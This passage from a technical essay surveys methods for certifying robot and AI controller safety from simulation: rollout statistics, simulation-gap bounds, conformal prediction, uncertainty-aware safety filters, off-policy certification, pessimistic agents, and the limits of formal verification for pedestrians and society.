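*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) applies this reasoning to robots. It treats the simulator as a random number generator that produces one number per run, such as the total cost or whether the robot fell. The statistics depend only on these numbers, so the physics can be arbitrarily complicated, with any number of contacts. This avoids the problem that makes set-based programs fail when a robot hand holds a can with four fingertips.

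Their method also works when some runs fail. If k of n runs fail, the upper bound on the failure probability is the largest q for which the probability of k or fewer failures is at least δ. At 95 per cent confidence, 59 runs without a failure give a bound of 5 per cent, and 59 runs with one failure give 7.8 per cent. They derive similar bounds for quantiles, the mean and the tail score. The last two require a known maximum for the cost, because otherwise a disaster too rare to appear in the sample could raise the true value without limit.

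They tested the bounds on simulated robots in MuJoCo with random starting states. For each bound, they estimated the true value from 10,000 runs and calculated the bound 1,000 times, each time from 100 new runs. The required confidence was only 80 per cent, and every type of bound was correct at least that often. The bounds on quantiles and failure probabilities were close to the true values, while those on the mean and the tail score were looser.

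In another test, a four-legged robot called Ant had to keep its body at a permitted height in at least 70 per cent of runs. Vincent and colleagues generated 20 random sequences of movements and judged each from only ten runs, again with a confidence of 80 per cent. At that confidence, a sequence passes if at most one run fails. Sequences that broke the requirement passed less than 20 per cent of the time, as the theory guarantees. But with so few runs, the test also rejects many good sequences. One that fails in only 10 per cent of runs would be rejected about one time in four. More runs would make such mistakes less common.

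The guarantee needs a correction when engineers compare many controllers and keep the one with the best result. Vincent and colleagues give the example of 100 identical controllers, each tested with its own random runs. One will get the best score by luck, so its score will overstate its performance. If each bound holds with probability 1 − δ, the bound for the best-scoring of m controllers may hold with a probability of only (1 − δ)ᵐ. For 20 controllers and 95 per cent confidence in each bound, this is 36 per cent.

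To restore the intended confidence, each controller has to pass a stricter test with

δ′ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)

in place of δ. For 20 controllers, δ′ is about 0.0026, and the number of runs needed to show a failure probability of at most 5 per cent rises from 59 to 117 for each controller. For 1,000 controllers it is 193. The requirement grows slowly, but leaving out the correction can be costly. Alternatively, the engineer can choose the winner first and then test it alone on 59 new runs.

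Vincent and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated robot hand turning over an egg whose density and friction varied at random from run to run. They compared 20 movement plans, with 30 runs each, and repeated the comparison 500 times. Without the correction, the bound for the winning plan was too optimistic and fell short of the intended 80 per cent confidence, but the corrected bound met that target.

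All these guarantees assume that the simulator reproduces the real probabilities exactly, which Vincent and colleagues concede never happens. They therefore also show that if the real failure probability is at most α higher than the simulated one, the engineer can add α to the bound. In tests with Ant, they gave the simulator the wrong spread of starting states, and the larger bounds still held with the stated confidence as long as the resulting difference was at most α.

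The allowance for simulator error quickly becomes the largest part of the problem. Suppose an engineer wants to show that a robot fails at most 5 per cent of the time. With a perfect simulator, this takes 59 runs. If the simulator may understate the failure probability by 2 percentage points, the engineer has to show that the simulated probability is at most 3 per cent, which takes 99 runs. If the simulator may understate it by 5 points, no number of runs is enough. For a claim of one failure in a million, the engineer would need about 3 million runs and evidence that the simulator's failure probability is wrong by less than one in a million.

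## Checking a cautious simulator against the real world

Evidence about a simulator's error has to come from the real system. If an engineer assumes a friction coefficient between 0.3 and 0.7, or gusts of at most 30 newtons, the real floor or weather may fall outside those limits. More simulation can't expose the mistake, because every simulated floor has friction within the assumed range.

### Comparing real steps with predicted sets

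The basic test is done one step at a time. The engineer records the real machine's state, the command it received and its next state, then computes the set of next states that the simulator allows. If the real next state is not in the set, the simulator is not conservative, and the engineer has to widen the set.

If the robot brakes from 2 metres per second with a friction coefficient between 0.3 and 0.7, its speed after a tenth of a second should be between 1.31 and 1.71 metres per second. A measured speed of 1.6 passes, but 1.95 fails, and the engineer has to decide what to widen. Lowering the bottom of the friction range to 0.05 would cover the measurement, but it would also raise the longest predicted stopping distance from 68 centimetres to about 4 metres. Suppose the next few recorded steps show normal braking, so the brakes had engaged 0.09 seconds late. Adding a delay of up to 0.09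 seconds would then cover the measurement and raise the longest stopping distance only to 86 centimetres. It is therefore better to find the cause of a failure before widening anything. The maximum delay should also be set somewhat above 0.09 seconds, because the brakes may be slower next time.

Sensor error complicates the test. If the speed sensor can be wrong by 0.05 metres per second, the true speed may be 1.73 when the sensor reads 1.68, and 1.73 is outside the set. A cautious engineer counts a reading as a pass only if every speed consistent with it is inside the set.

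A single failed test disproves containment, but passes support only a statistical claim. Under the sampling rule that reactor engineers use, if 299 independent tests of single steps all pass, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of such steps fall outside their predicted sets. This is weak protection for a run of 100 steps, which could still average one escape. To show with the same confidence that at most one step in 10,000 escapes, we need about 30,000 passes. Testing whole runs is often more efficient, since 299 runs that stay inside the predicted sets from start to finish directly support the claim that at most 1 per cent of runs contain an escape.

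The rule also assumes that the tests resemble later use. A hundred steps from one skid cover only one floor. Engineers tend to collect data at low speeds and far from walls to avoid damage, so the sets remain untested where a mistake would matter most. Testing also requires fresh recordings, because a set widened to fit 299 recorded steps contains them all by construction.

### Bounding the gap between recorded states

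However many steps engineers record, a proof of safety also has to cover the states in between. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, do this with a mathematical bound. They start with a simple model f, which predicts one next state, and a detailed simulator f̂, whose result also depends on random noise w. For each state variable they look for a simulation-gap function γ(x, u), a gap bound that depends on the state x and the command u:

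| E f̂(x, u, w) − f(x, u) | ≤ γ(x, u),

where E is the average over the noise. They can then design a controller for the simple model that withstands any disturbance up to γ.

To find γ, they choose sample states so that every possible state lies within a distance ε of one of them. For each sample and each command, they run the detailed simulator for one step 1,000 times, average the results and subtract the simple model's prediction. A program then fits a simple function of x and u, such as a weighted sum of position, heading and speed, that is as low as possible while staying above all the measured gaps.

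The fitted function covers only the samples, so the researchers add two terms:

γ(x, u) = fitted function + Lε + δ.

The term Lε accounts for the states between samples. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast an output can change as the state changes, and L is the sum of these constants for the model, the simulator and the fitted function. The researchers estimate L from data. Contact can break such a limit, as it can in a grid search over friction.

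The term δ allows for error in the averages, since 1,000 noisy runs don't give the exact mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that an average of N runs is off by more than δ is at most σ²/(Nδ²), where σ² is the variance of a single run. The researchers estimated this variance and multiplied the estimate by about ten to be safe. They kept a similar margin when fitting the function.

The main test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the simulator Gazebo. The robot had to reach a target in a 4-by-4-metre arena without touching obstacles. The variance limit for its position was 0.007. With 1,000 runs and a δ of 0.05, the probability of an error larger than δ is therefore at most 0.28 per cent. (The paper lists δ as 0.01, but only 0.05 reproduces its stated probability and final bound.) The bound is about 11 centimetres: 1 from the fitted gap, 0.2 from the unsampled states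 and 10 from the two statistical margins.

An earlier method by the same group assumed the simulator had no noise. The controller designed with that method's bound hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs, all from the same starting point. The controller designed with the new bound had no collisions in 1,000 runs from that point, which puts its collision rate there below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In a second test, with a pendulum in another simulator, the old controller let the speed leave its permitted range, while the new one kept the average speed over 1,000 runs within it.

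The paper states a guarantee of 95.95 per cent for the TurtleBot, but only for its average path. If a robot hits the left wall of a corridor in half its runs and the right wall in the other half, its average path goes down the middle and touches neither. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge this limit and plan to work on guarantees for the actual path. The percentage is also less reliable than it looks, because Chebyshev's inequality limits the error for each combination of state and command separately, and a run passes through many of them.

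Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. The bound applies to a step of 0.01 seconds, in which the robot can drive at most 1 centimetre, so a controller could hardly withstand a push of 11 centimetres at every step. Covering the arena at the stated density would take at least 4.9 million sample states. Testing 441 commands 1,000 times each in every state would take over two trillion simulated steps, far too many for the reported 8.7 hours on a desktop computer, unless the researchers used a shortcut such as treating all positions as equivalent. The collision counts are therefore better evidence for the method than its stated confidence is.

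More importantly for a conservative simulator, the researchers measured the gap between a simple model and the Gazebo simulator. They assume Gazebo is close to reality and leave measuring the gap with real data to future work. The same formulas would apply, but somebody would have to put a real robot into exactly the same state 1,000 times for every sample and command.

### Conformal prediction in one step

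Conformal prediction uses a record of past errors to set a margin for the next prediction. It doesn't require repeated trials from the same state or a Lipschitz constant. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) describes the most widely used form, called split conformal prediction because it sets aside some data not used to build the model.

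Suppose an engineer records 19 real stops and notes by how much the simulator mispredicted each stopping distance. To cover the next stop with a probability of 90 per cent, the engineer sorts the 19 errors and takes the one at position

(19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18,

counting from the smallest. If the 18th error is 4 centimetres and the simulator predicts a stop after 41 centimetres, the interval runs from 37 to 45.

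This works because the new stop is one more draw of the same kind as the recorded stops. Its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and in 18 of them it is no larger than the 18th recorded error. The argument requires no assumption about the simulator's equations, so it also covers structural errors, although a bad simulator will get a wide interval.

High confidence requires many recordings. For 99 per cent confidence the engineer needs at least 99, and to cover all but one case in a million, at least 999,999. The probability is also an average, so if one floor in ten is slippery and all the large errors occur there, a 90 per cent interval can be wrong every time on those floors.

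The ranking argument relies on the recorded and new cases being exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Successive steps of one run are not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before. A new controller may also violate the assumption by driving the machine into states the old one never reached, so a team that retrains its controller needs new recordings.

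### From one step to a whole run

One way to cover a run is to give each step its own interval and add up the probabilities of error. For 90 per cent confidence over 20 steps, each step then needs 99.5 per cent, which makes the intervals wide. Ma and colleagues use a tighter method that treats the whole run as one case. Its score is the largest weighted error in the run,

s = max( w₁s₁, w₂s₂, …, w_T s_T ),

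where s₁ is the error at the first step, T is the number of steps and the weights w add up to 1. If q is the conformal limit on s, the error at step t is at most q/w_t. Errors usually grow during a run, so the method can give early steps large weights and narrow intervals and later steps small weights and wide ones. It chooses the weights that make q as small as possible.

Conformal reachability combines such intervals with reachability analysis. Ma and colleagues train a neural network to predict the next state and widen each prediction by its conformal interval. They then compute the set of states the machine could reach at each step under its controller. If the real error stays within its interval at every step, these sets contain the real run, so the run is safe if no set includes an unsafe state. They require the whole run to be safe with a stated probability, which is stricter than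 limiting the average cost.

The researchers use the same calculation to train the controller and the prediction network together, so that the controller earns a high reward and the sets stay safe for as many steps as possible. They tested the method on seven control problems that involved balancing a pole, following a lane, flying a drone and navigating around obstacles. They report that their controllers had the strongest provable guarantees of the methods compared and still earned high rewards.

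### Treating an unfamiliar prediction as a hazard

A conformal interval holds for situations like the recorded ones, but a learned world model can fail badly in others. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The training images never showed the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted such a drive, the car in its predicted images jumped out of the region to a safe place, so a safety check that relies on these predictions would approve the drive.

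Their method, UNISafe, treats any prediction the model is too unsure about as a failure, just like a collision. To measure how unsure it is, they train several neural networks to make the same prediction. If all of them predict that a block will land somewhere within the same 2 centimetres, the spread reflects chance. If each is confident of a different spot, they lack relevant training data. UNISafe isolates the second kind of uncertainty:

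u = H(all predictions pooled) − average of H(each prediction),

where H measures how spread out a prediction is. When the networks agree, the two terms are equal and u is zero, however noisy the outcome.

The limit ε on u comes from conformal prediction. The steps within a run depend on each other, so the researchers first reduce each held-out run to one number, a high quantile of its u values, and then rank the runs. A combined safety margin,

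min{ margin to known failures, κ(ε − u) },

with κ a positive constant, becomes negative when the model predicts a failure or when u exceeds ε. From this margin, the program learns a safety value and a fallback controller, much as ISAACS does with a margin to obstacles. Before each action, it predicts the next state. If the safety value there is too low, the fallback takes over.

In one test, UNISafe trained on 1,000 runs that never entered the forbidden region. With the conformal limit, it correctly classified 95 per cent of the unsafe states and 93 per cent of the safe ones. Raising the limit by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it caught to 43 per cent, and lowering it by 0.3 cut the share of safe states it classified correctly to 85 per cent.

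The researchers then had a simulated arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. They ran the same task controller from 1,000 random starts with different filters. The figures are percentages:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
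| UNISafe, with chance counted as ignorance | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

The last version failed slightly less often than UNISafe but was so cautious that it finished no more than a quarter of its attempts. UNISafe still failed in one run in five, so it is far from conservative.

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, the game in which players pull blocks from a tower. They trained the world model on 720 runs, of which 90 ended in failure. They then replayed 50 recorded sequences of commands that had toppled the tower, and let the filter replace dangerous actions. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with a filter that covered only known failures.

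UNISafe's conformal guarantee limits only false alarms, in which the system flags a familiar movement as unfamiliar. The researchers had no sample of unknown dangers to calibrate with, so the guarantee does not limit how often the system treats an unfamiliar danger as familiar. The world model can also be wrong about familiar situations, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

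### Watching for a broken assumption

UNISafe checks predictions before the machine acts, but a machine can also check them afterwards by running the containment test during use. After each step, a monitor checks whether the measured state lies inside the predicted set. If it doesn't, some assumption of the simulator has failed, and the machine switches to a fallback such as stopping.

The monitor has to raise an alarm while the fallback can still work. Suppose the robot brakes from 2 metres per second with a wall 80 centimetres away, and the real friction is 0.2. After a tenth of a second it has lost only 0.2 metres per second, less than the simulator allows, and the monitor correctly raises an alarm. But the robot needs about a metre to stop on this floor, so it hits the wall. A brief brake test two metres earlier would have revealed the problem in time.

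False alarms limit how tight the sets can be. With steps of 4 milliseconds, sets that contain 99 per cent of real next states would raise an average of 2.5 false alarms per second. An engineer can widen the sets or have the monitor react only when several states fall outside them in a short time, but both make the monitor slower to detect a real change.

The fallback needs separate evidence that it works, because it may rely on the same false assumption as the simulator if engineers used that simulator to design it. UNISafe carries this risk because it learns its fallback inside the world model. Its guarantees also depend on the robot starting in a safe and familiar state and meeting no unknown disturbances. Seo and colleagues therefore call for a further monitor that detects when the whole system is no longer reliable.

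### Identifying the real environment after deployment

A machine can use its observations to correct the simulator's assumptions as well as to detect failures. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) train a controller in many simulated environments and give it a short list of numbers, z, that describes the current one. The controller can then brake earlier on a slippery floor than on a dry one. In the real environment, a neural network estimates z from the first N observed steps.

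Until the estimate is good, the controller may act as if it were somewhere else. Han and Feng prove a limit on the resulting harm:

expected cost ≤ d + L · e(N).

Here d is the cost limit used in training, e(N) is the average error in z after N real steps, and L is a Lipschitz constant that limits how fast the cost changes with z. If the limit is 10, L is 4 and the average error is 0.5, the expected cost can be as high as 12. The controller should therefore start out cautious enough to lower the expected cost by at least 2. It does this by scoring each action by the worst part of its predicted range of costs instead of the average. As e(N) shrinks, the controller becomes less cautious.

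The proof assumes that the real environment lies within the range of simulated ones, and that the controller would be safe there if it had the true z. Both are versions of the empirical claim that one might have expected the bound to replace. The researchers also use simulations to estimate L, e(N) and the benefit of caution, so an error in the simulator affects the safety margin meant to cover that error. Finally, they prove only that a safe setting exists once N exceeds some minimum, so the guarantee doesn't cover the first real steps, when the machine has the least information.

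They compared their method with four others in two tasks, navigating around hazards and driving in traffic. The "deployment" took place in 64 new simulated environments, some of them well outside the training conditions:

| Training method | Navigation: reward | Navigation: cost (limit 10) | Driving: cost (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One best-estimate simulator | 91.4 | 29.6 | 31.0 |
| Random parameters | 83.2 | 35.9 | 21.6 |
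| Adversary that disturbs the sensors | 12.9 | 24.1 | 27.8 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 | 18.5 |
| Han and Feng | 49.6 | 8.9 | 16.8 |

All five had met the navigation limit in training, but only the last met it on average in the new environments. When Han and Feng removed the cautious start from their method, the navigation cost began above the limit and fell as the estimate of z improved. The method assumes that the environment stays the same, so it would need a separate way to detect a sudden change, such as a road turning icy.

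### Certifying a controller without trusting the simulator

Dejavu, the method described in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, doesn't require the simulator to resemble reality. The simulator only produces candidate controllers. Dejavu judges each candidate using real runs of an older controller already known to be safe, so the candidate doesn't act in the real environment until it has passed.

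This is possible if the older controller chooses its actions partly at random. Suppose it brakes early half the time, with an average harm of 0.1, and late half the time, with an average harm of 0.6. A candidate would brake early in 80 per cent of cases. Early braking is 1.6 times as common under the candidate and late braking 0.4 times as common, so the engineer multiplies the recorded harms by these weights:

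0.5 × 1.6 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.2.

This is the candidate's average harm, compared with 0.35 for the older controller. The calculation uses only the two controllers' known probabilities and what really happened after each action. The safety argument therefore depends on real outcomes instead of the simulator, so a bad simulator can produce bad candidates but can't make the test more lenient.

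The older controller must sometimes do whatever the candidate would do. If it never brakes late, its records can't be used to evaluate late braking. The weights of successive actions are also multiplied over a run, and a hundred weights of 1.6 multiply to more than 10²⁰, so a few runs would dominate the estimate. Dejavu therefore trains candidates to stay close to the older controller and caps the total weight at about 2.7.

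The cap introduces an error on the dangerous side, because cutting a large weight lowers the estimated cost. The proof assumes that no weight reaches the cap, but some did in the experiments, so the proof doesn't strictly cover these tests. In a simulated running task, an average of only 80 per cent of the total weight remained after capping. If this share were the same at every step, the paper's own limit on the error would be about 20, four times the permitted cost of 5, though the actual error may have been much smaller.

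Dejavu tests a candidate with imaginary bets that its cost is below the limit. If the cost were at or above the limit, the bets would be fair or unfavourable, and a gambler would have at most a one-in-20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. A twentyfold gain at any point is therefore evidence at 95 per cent confidence that the candidate is safe. Engineers can check after every batch of runs and stop as soon as the candidate passes, whereas the 59-run rule requires them to fix the number of runs in advance.

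The simplest version covers an unlimited series of updates by giving half of the total permitted risk to the first test, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third and so on, so that the shares never add up to more than the whole. Dejavu improves on this by passing a successful test's share on to later tests. The experiments allowed a total risk of 10 per cent that any controller in the series would exceed the cost limit, including 2.5 per cent for the possibility that the first one was already unsafe. As with SPiDR, "safe" here refers only to the average cost.

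The tests covered simulated running, navigation among hazards and crossing an icy grid, with 20 repetitions each. Dejavu met its guarantee in all three and earned more reward than SPiDR and the one other method that stayed safe. A method that learned directly in the target environment earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit. The "real" environment was a second simulator with different settings, such as motors 10 to 30 per cent stronger, so the method remains unproven on a physical machine.

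Checking the simulator against the real world would take a lot of data. The running task used an average of 9.6 million steps in the target environment, or roughly 9,600 runs of 1,000 steps. When random variation dominates, a candidate whose cost is half as far below the limit needs about four times as many runs. The runs must also be independent and the environment must not change, but a real robot's joints and tyres would wear over thousands of runs.

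## Why complex systems defeat cautious simulation

Most of the guarantees so far cover a few seconds of behavior in machines with a few uncertain quantities. A busy warehouse or a city street has many more uncertain quantities, includes people, and must be simulated for much longer. Cautious simulation is less effective on such systems for several reasons, each with a partial remedy.

### Too many combinations to try

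A warehouse robot might easily have 12 uncertain parameters, such as the grip of each tyre, the height of its load and the delay of its brakes. A parameter sweep that tests every combination of ten values for each needs 10¹² runs, which take about 32 years at 1,000 runs per second. With 20 values for each, the sweep takes about 130,000 years.

Trying only the extreme values takes 4,096 runs, or about four seconds, but it can miss a danger in the middle of a range, as it did on the steepening ramp. If a parameter can change during a run, there are too many combinations of extremes to try. For example, if the friction can change at each of 100 steps, its two extreme values alone give about 10³⁰ possible sequences.

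The best reply is that most parameters hardly matter. If only three of the 12 affect safety, testing ten values of each takes 1,000 runs, which take a second in total. But engineers often look for the important parameters by changing one at a time, which misses those that do harm only in combination. For example, a robot with a 0.6-metre track that skids sideways will slide without tipping if the friction coefficient is 0.4 and its centre of mass is 0.3 metres up. It still slides if only the friction rises to 0.8 or only the centre of mass rises to 0.6 metres. If both rise to these values, it tips over, so an engineer who tested them separately might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

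Random sampling works with any number of parameters, since 59 passing runs support the same claim for 12 parameters as for one, but it can miss rare combinations of values. With many parameters, engineers can therefore usually show only that failures are rare, not that they never happen, and to show this they need to know how likely each parameter value is.

### Errors that grow exponentially

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. A double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from the end of another, is chaotic when it swings widely. If a starting error δ grows as δe^(λt), it reaches a size L after a time

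t = ln(L/δ) / λ.

Suppose λ is 1 per second and a prediction is useless once it is a metre off. Better measurements then help very little:

| Error at the start | Time until the error is 1 metre |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 6.9 s |
| 1 micrometre | 13.8 s |
| 0.1 nanometres, about the width of an atom | 23.0 s |

Measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the prediction by only another 6.9 seconds. The computer's arithmetic sets a similar limit. Most programs keep about 16 significant digits, so rounding error alone in a position of about one metre can grow to a metre in 37 seconds.

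Computing with sets of possible states doesn't solve this. These sets, called enclosures, often grow because their shapes fit the possible states poorly, and better shapes reduce that growth. But in a chaotic system the outcomes themselves spread out, so any set that contains them must grow at least as fast as they spread.

A safety requirement might not depend on the details that chaos makes unpredictable. If the arms of the double pendulum measure one metre in total, it can't hit a person standing two metres from the pivot, however wildly it swings. Feedback also helps by limiting how far errors grow. If a controller corrects a robot's position every tenth of a second, an error of 1 millimetre grows to only 1.1 millimetres before the next correction. Feedback works only while the controller can measure the error and apply enough force to undo it. Once a robot arm has thrown a part, for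 example, it can't correct the part's flight.

### Contacts that flip the outcome

Collisions can amplify errors even faster. Suppose a ball bounces among round posts, travelling 30 centimetres between bounces, and the centres of the ball and the post are 6 centimetres apart at each impact. If a nearly head-on hit is 1 millimetre off to one side, the ball is about 11 millimetres off when it reaches the next post. After another bounce the error is about 12 centimetres, and the simulator can no longer predict which post the ball will hit.

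Because of friction, a tiny change in slope can set a stationary box sliding quickly. A box stays put on a ramp as long as the tangent of the slope angle is below the coefficient of friction. If the coefficient is 0.5, the box stays still at 26.5 degrees and slides at 26.6. Sliding friction is usually lower than the friction that holds a box in place. If the sliding coefficient is 0.4, the box reaches the foot of a 2-metre ramp at 1.9 metres per second. No angle in between gives a slow slide, so an engineer who has tested both angles can't estimate the speeds between them by assuming a gradual change.

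For some contacts, the equations have no solution at all, or more than one. This is Painlevé's paradox, after the French mathematician Paul Painlevé. Imagine a rod sliding across a rough floor with its lower end in front, like a piece of chalk that someone pushes across a blackboard. The usual model assumes that both bodies are perfectly rigid and that friction equals μ times the contact force N. The upward acceleration of the rod's tip is then

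a = b + pN,

where b is the acceleration the tip would have without any contact force, and p depends on the rod's shape, its angle and μ. The floor can push but not pull, so N can't be negative. The tip can't sink into the floor, so a can't be negative either. If the tip is lifting off, N must be zero.

Normally p is positive, so a larger contact force pushes the tip up harder, and exactly one value of N fits. But friction also turns the rod in the direction that digs its tip into the floor, and enough friction makes p negative. If b is also negative, no value of N fits, because the tip would sink without a contact force and any force makes it sink faster. If b is positive, two values fit. The tip can lift off with N = 0 or stay down with N = −b/p. For a uniform rod, the paradox occurs only if μ is above 4/3, which is more than rubber reaches on dry asphalt. If most of the rod's mass is near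 its middle, the paradox can occur with μ below 0.7.

Real bodies deform slightly, so a simulator that treats each contact as a very stiff spring can always calculate a motion, but that motion may depend on a stiffness that nobody has measured. A conservative simulator would have to follow both motions when two are possible and report "unsafe" when it finds none, which would produce more false alarms. The simplest remedy is to require the machine not to touch anything, but this doesn't work for a robot that has to pick things up. Designers can also choose contacts that reduce uncertainty. For example, a ball dropped into a bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever it first lands.

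### The worst of several models

Even a complete sweep explores only the equations in the simulator. No friction value could give Gazebo's ball the rolling resistance that its engine lacked, and no range for the lag could correct the wrong equation for the balancing board. Engineers can guard against such structural errors by writing several models with different equations and judging each controller by its worst result. If V(π, m) is the reward that controller π earns in model m, they choose the π that maximises

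min over m in M of V(π, m),

where M is the set of candidate models.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build an idealised learning agent on this rule. Cohen's post of the same title (michaelcohen, 2020) explains how it works. The agent gives every model a probability and updates these probabilities as observations arrive. It then takes the most probable models, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least β, a number between 0 and 1, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward over those models.

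Suppose a delivery robot considers four models of a floor:

| Floor | Probability | Reward for driving fast | Reward for driving slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.60 | 10 | 5 |
| Wet | 0.25 | 6 | 5 |
| Oily | 0.10 | 0 | 4 |
| Icy | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

With β = 0.8, the agent considers only the dry and wet floors. Driving fast earns at least 6 on these and driving slowly only 5, so it drives fast. With β = 0.9, it also considers the oily floor and slows down, because driving fast could now earn nothing. With β = 0.99, it considers all four floors and can guarantee a reward of only 1.

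The agent can also leave the decision to a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. It estimates the mentor's reward by sampling a world model and a mentor model according to their probabilities. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin. If the robot's mentor would earn about 3, the robot decides for itself when β is 0.9 but may well defer when β is 0.99.

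Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. Their safety result concerns unprecedented events. Given a limit on an event's computational complexity and any small δ, there is a β for which, with probability 1 − δ, the agent never takes an action that immediately causes the event unless it has happened before. The designers need only an upper limit on the computation it takes to recognise the disaster they fear, not a description of it. An action that eventually leads to the disaster counts as a different event, which may be more complex and so require a higher β.

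All this assumes that the true environment is one of the agent's models. If the floor slopes but is level in all four models, the worst of their predictions may still be too optimistic. A false model can still protect the robot if it is harsher than reality. The icy model, for example, may make the robot move slowly enough to handle a gentle slope. But an agent that looks for a high score in every model will tend to find plans that all the models overrate, just as a learned controller exploits the errors of a single simulator.

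A true model can also be in the set and still have no influence. Suppose a corner the robot has never visited is icy. Models with and without the ice fit the robot's observations equally well, so their relative probabilities depend only on its initial assumptions. If the model with the ice is too improbable to fall within β, the robot ignores it.

In theory, the agent can avoid omissions by considering an enormous set of models. michaelcohen concedes that such an agent is "definitely not tractable", and that with a β high enough to be safe it might never do much better than people. Rohin Shah adds in a comment on the post that the agent may end up always deferring to its mentor. As a practical substitute, the post suggests an adversary that looks for a simple model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan turn out badly. The adversary could expose an omission such as a slope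 or a patch of ice, but only if its modelling language can express it.

### People who may do anything

The laws of physics are little help in predicting whether a pedestrian will step into the road, even though the pedestrian's body obeys them. A physical prediction would have to start from the state of the brain. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an online critique of guarantees based on models, cites a project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce 1.4 million petabytes, and a map of its structure still wouldn't show what the pedestrian is about to do.

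Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, since an accurate one would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They would therefore have the model allow every path a pedestrian could take. Computer scientists call such a model nondeterministic, because it lists what may happen without assigning probabilities.

The price of this caution is easy to calculate. Suppose anyone beside a road may run into it at 3 metres per second at any moment, and a car brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.1 seconds. To be sure that its front never hits the runner, the car must always be able either to stop in time or to get past first. This limits its speed to

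v ≤ 2a(T − r),

where a is the braking deceleration, T is the time the runner needs to reach the car's path and r is the braking delay.

| Pedestrian's distance from the car's path | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 3 m | about 45 km/h |
| 2 m | about 29 km/h |
| 1 m | about 12 km/h |
| 0.3 m | 0 |

One person waiting at the kerb could therefore stop the traffic. If the model assumes that pedestrians only walk, at 1.4 metres per second, the limit at a distance of 1 metre rises from 12 to 31 kilometres per hour. But then the model is wrong whenever a child runs after a ball. There may be no set of assumed behaviours that includes everything that really happens and still allows any useful action.

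The dilemma is worse when the effects pass through a whole society. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* considers a proof that a chatbot's answers won't spread misinformation. Someone might post an answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the developers can't know whose minds to model. If they allow for every possible reader and reaction, almost any answer could lead to harm, and the chatbot wouldn't be able to say anything.

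Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining strict models of a system's engineered parts with looser models of its social surroundings. This makes the proof easier for the engineered parts, but the combined guarantee still depends on the looser models. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme on mathematical guarantees, includes models of climate, epidemics and economies among the programme's long-term applications. For these, she expects that researchers may have to shift their aim "from correctness to consistency". They would check that a model's parts and the evidence fit together, which makes the model easier to trust and improve. But a consistent model can still be wrong, so this check can't show that a policy based on the model is safe.

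### Not causing accidents

Driving can avoid the dilemma because traffic laws already define what people may expect of each other. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, an online post, proposes requiring proof only that a car won't cause an accident, not that it will never be in one. The post relies on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules on matters such as safe distances and right of way. A car that follows RSS causes no crashes if its sensors work and everyone else follows the rules. Engineers can estimate separately how often the sensors fail.

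RSS requires a car to drive so that, after its reaction time and while braking, it stays at least 50 centimetres away from pedestrians. On a residential street, it must also give way to them. But it doesn't have to allow for someone who leaps out from behind an obstacle. The car's driving program can be a neural network that nobody can verify, as long as simple, verified code blocks any command that would break the rules.

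Readers of the post disagreed about what such a proof is worth. One objected that it describes a toy world, since a road may be more slippery than the car estimates and real pedestrians don't follow formal rules. Tom Dietterich argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the car would have to recognise perfectly when it met something new. The post's defender accepted this general point but kept the narrower claim, and added "modulo assumptions" to the title at Dietterich's suggestion.

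Another reader doubted that the blocking code could work, arguing that it would either restrict the car too much for it to drive well or permit actions that nobody could prove safe. The reply was that most of the rules come down to limiting the car's speed, which is easy to check. That seems right for keeping a safe distance on a motorway, but it is less convincing for a crowded junction, where the code first has to identify the people and objects there.

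Changing the requirement makes the proof possible but weakens the guarantee, because a car that is not to blame for a crash can injure a pedestrian just as badly. Blame can also be hard to assign. If a car skids on ice, for example, the city may be at fault for not salting the road. Still, the rules replace a vague hope about other people's behaviour with a list of assumptions that regulators can compare with accident records.

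### How a small error rate adds up

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex, or too chaotic, to model accurately. Their main reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which then becomes part of the guarantee. As a simple example, suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If a controller provably meets the requirement in the model for n steps, it meets it in reality with a probability of at least

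(1 − ε)ⁿ.

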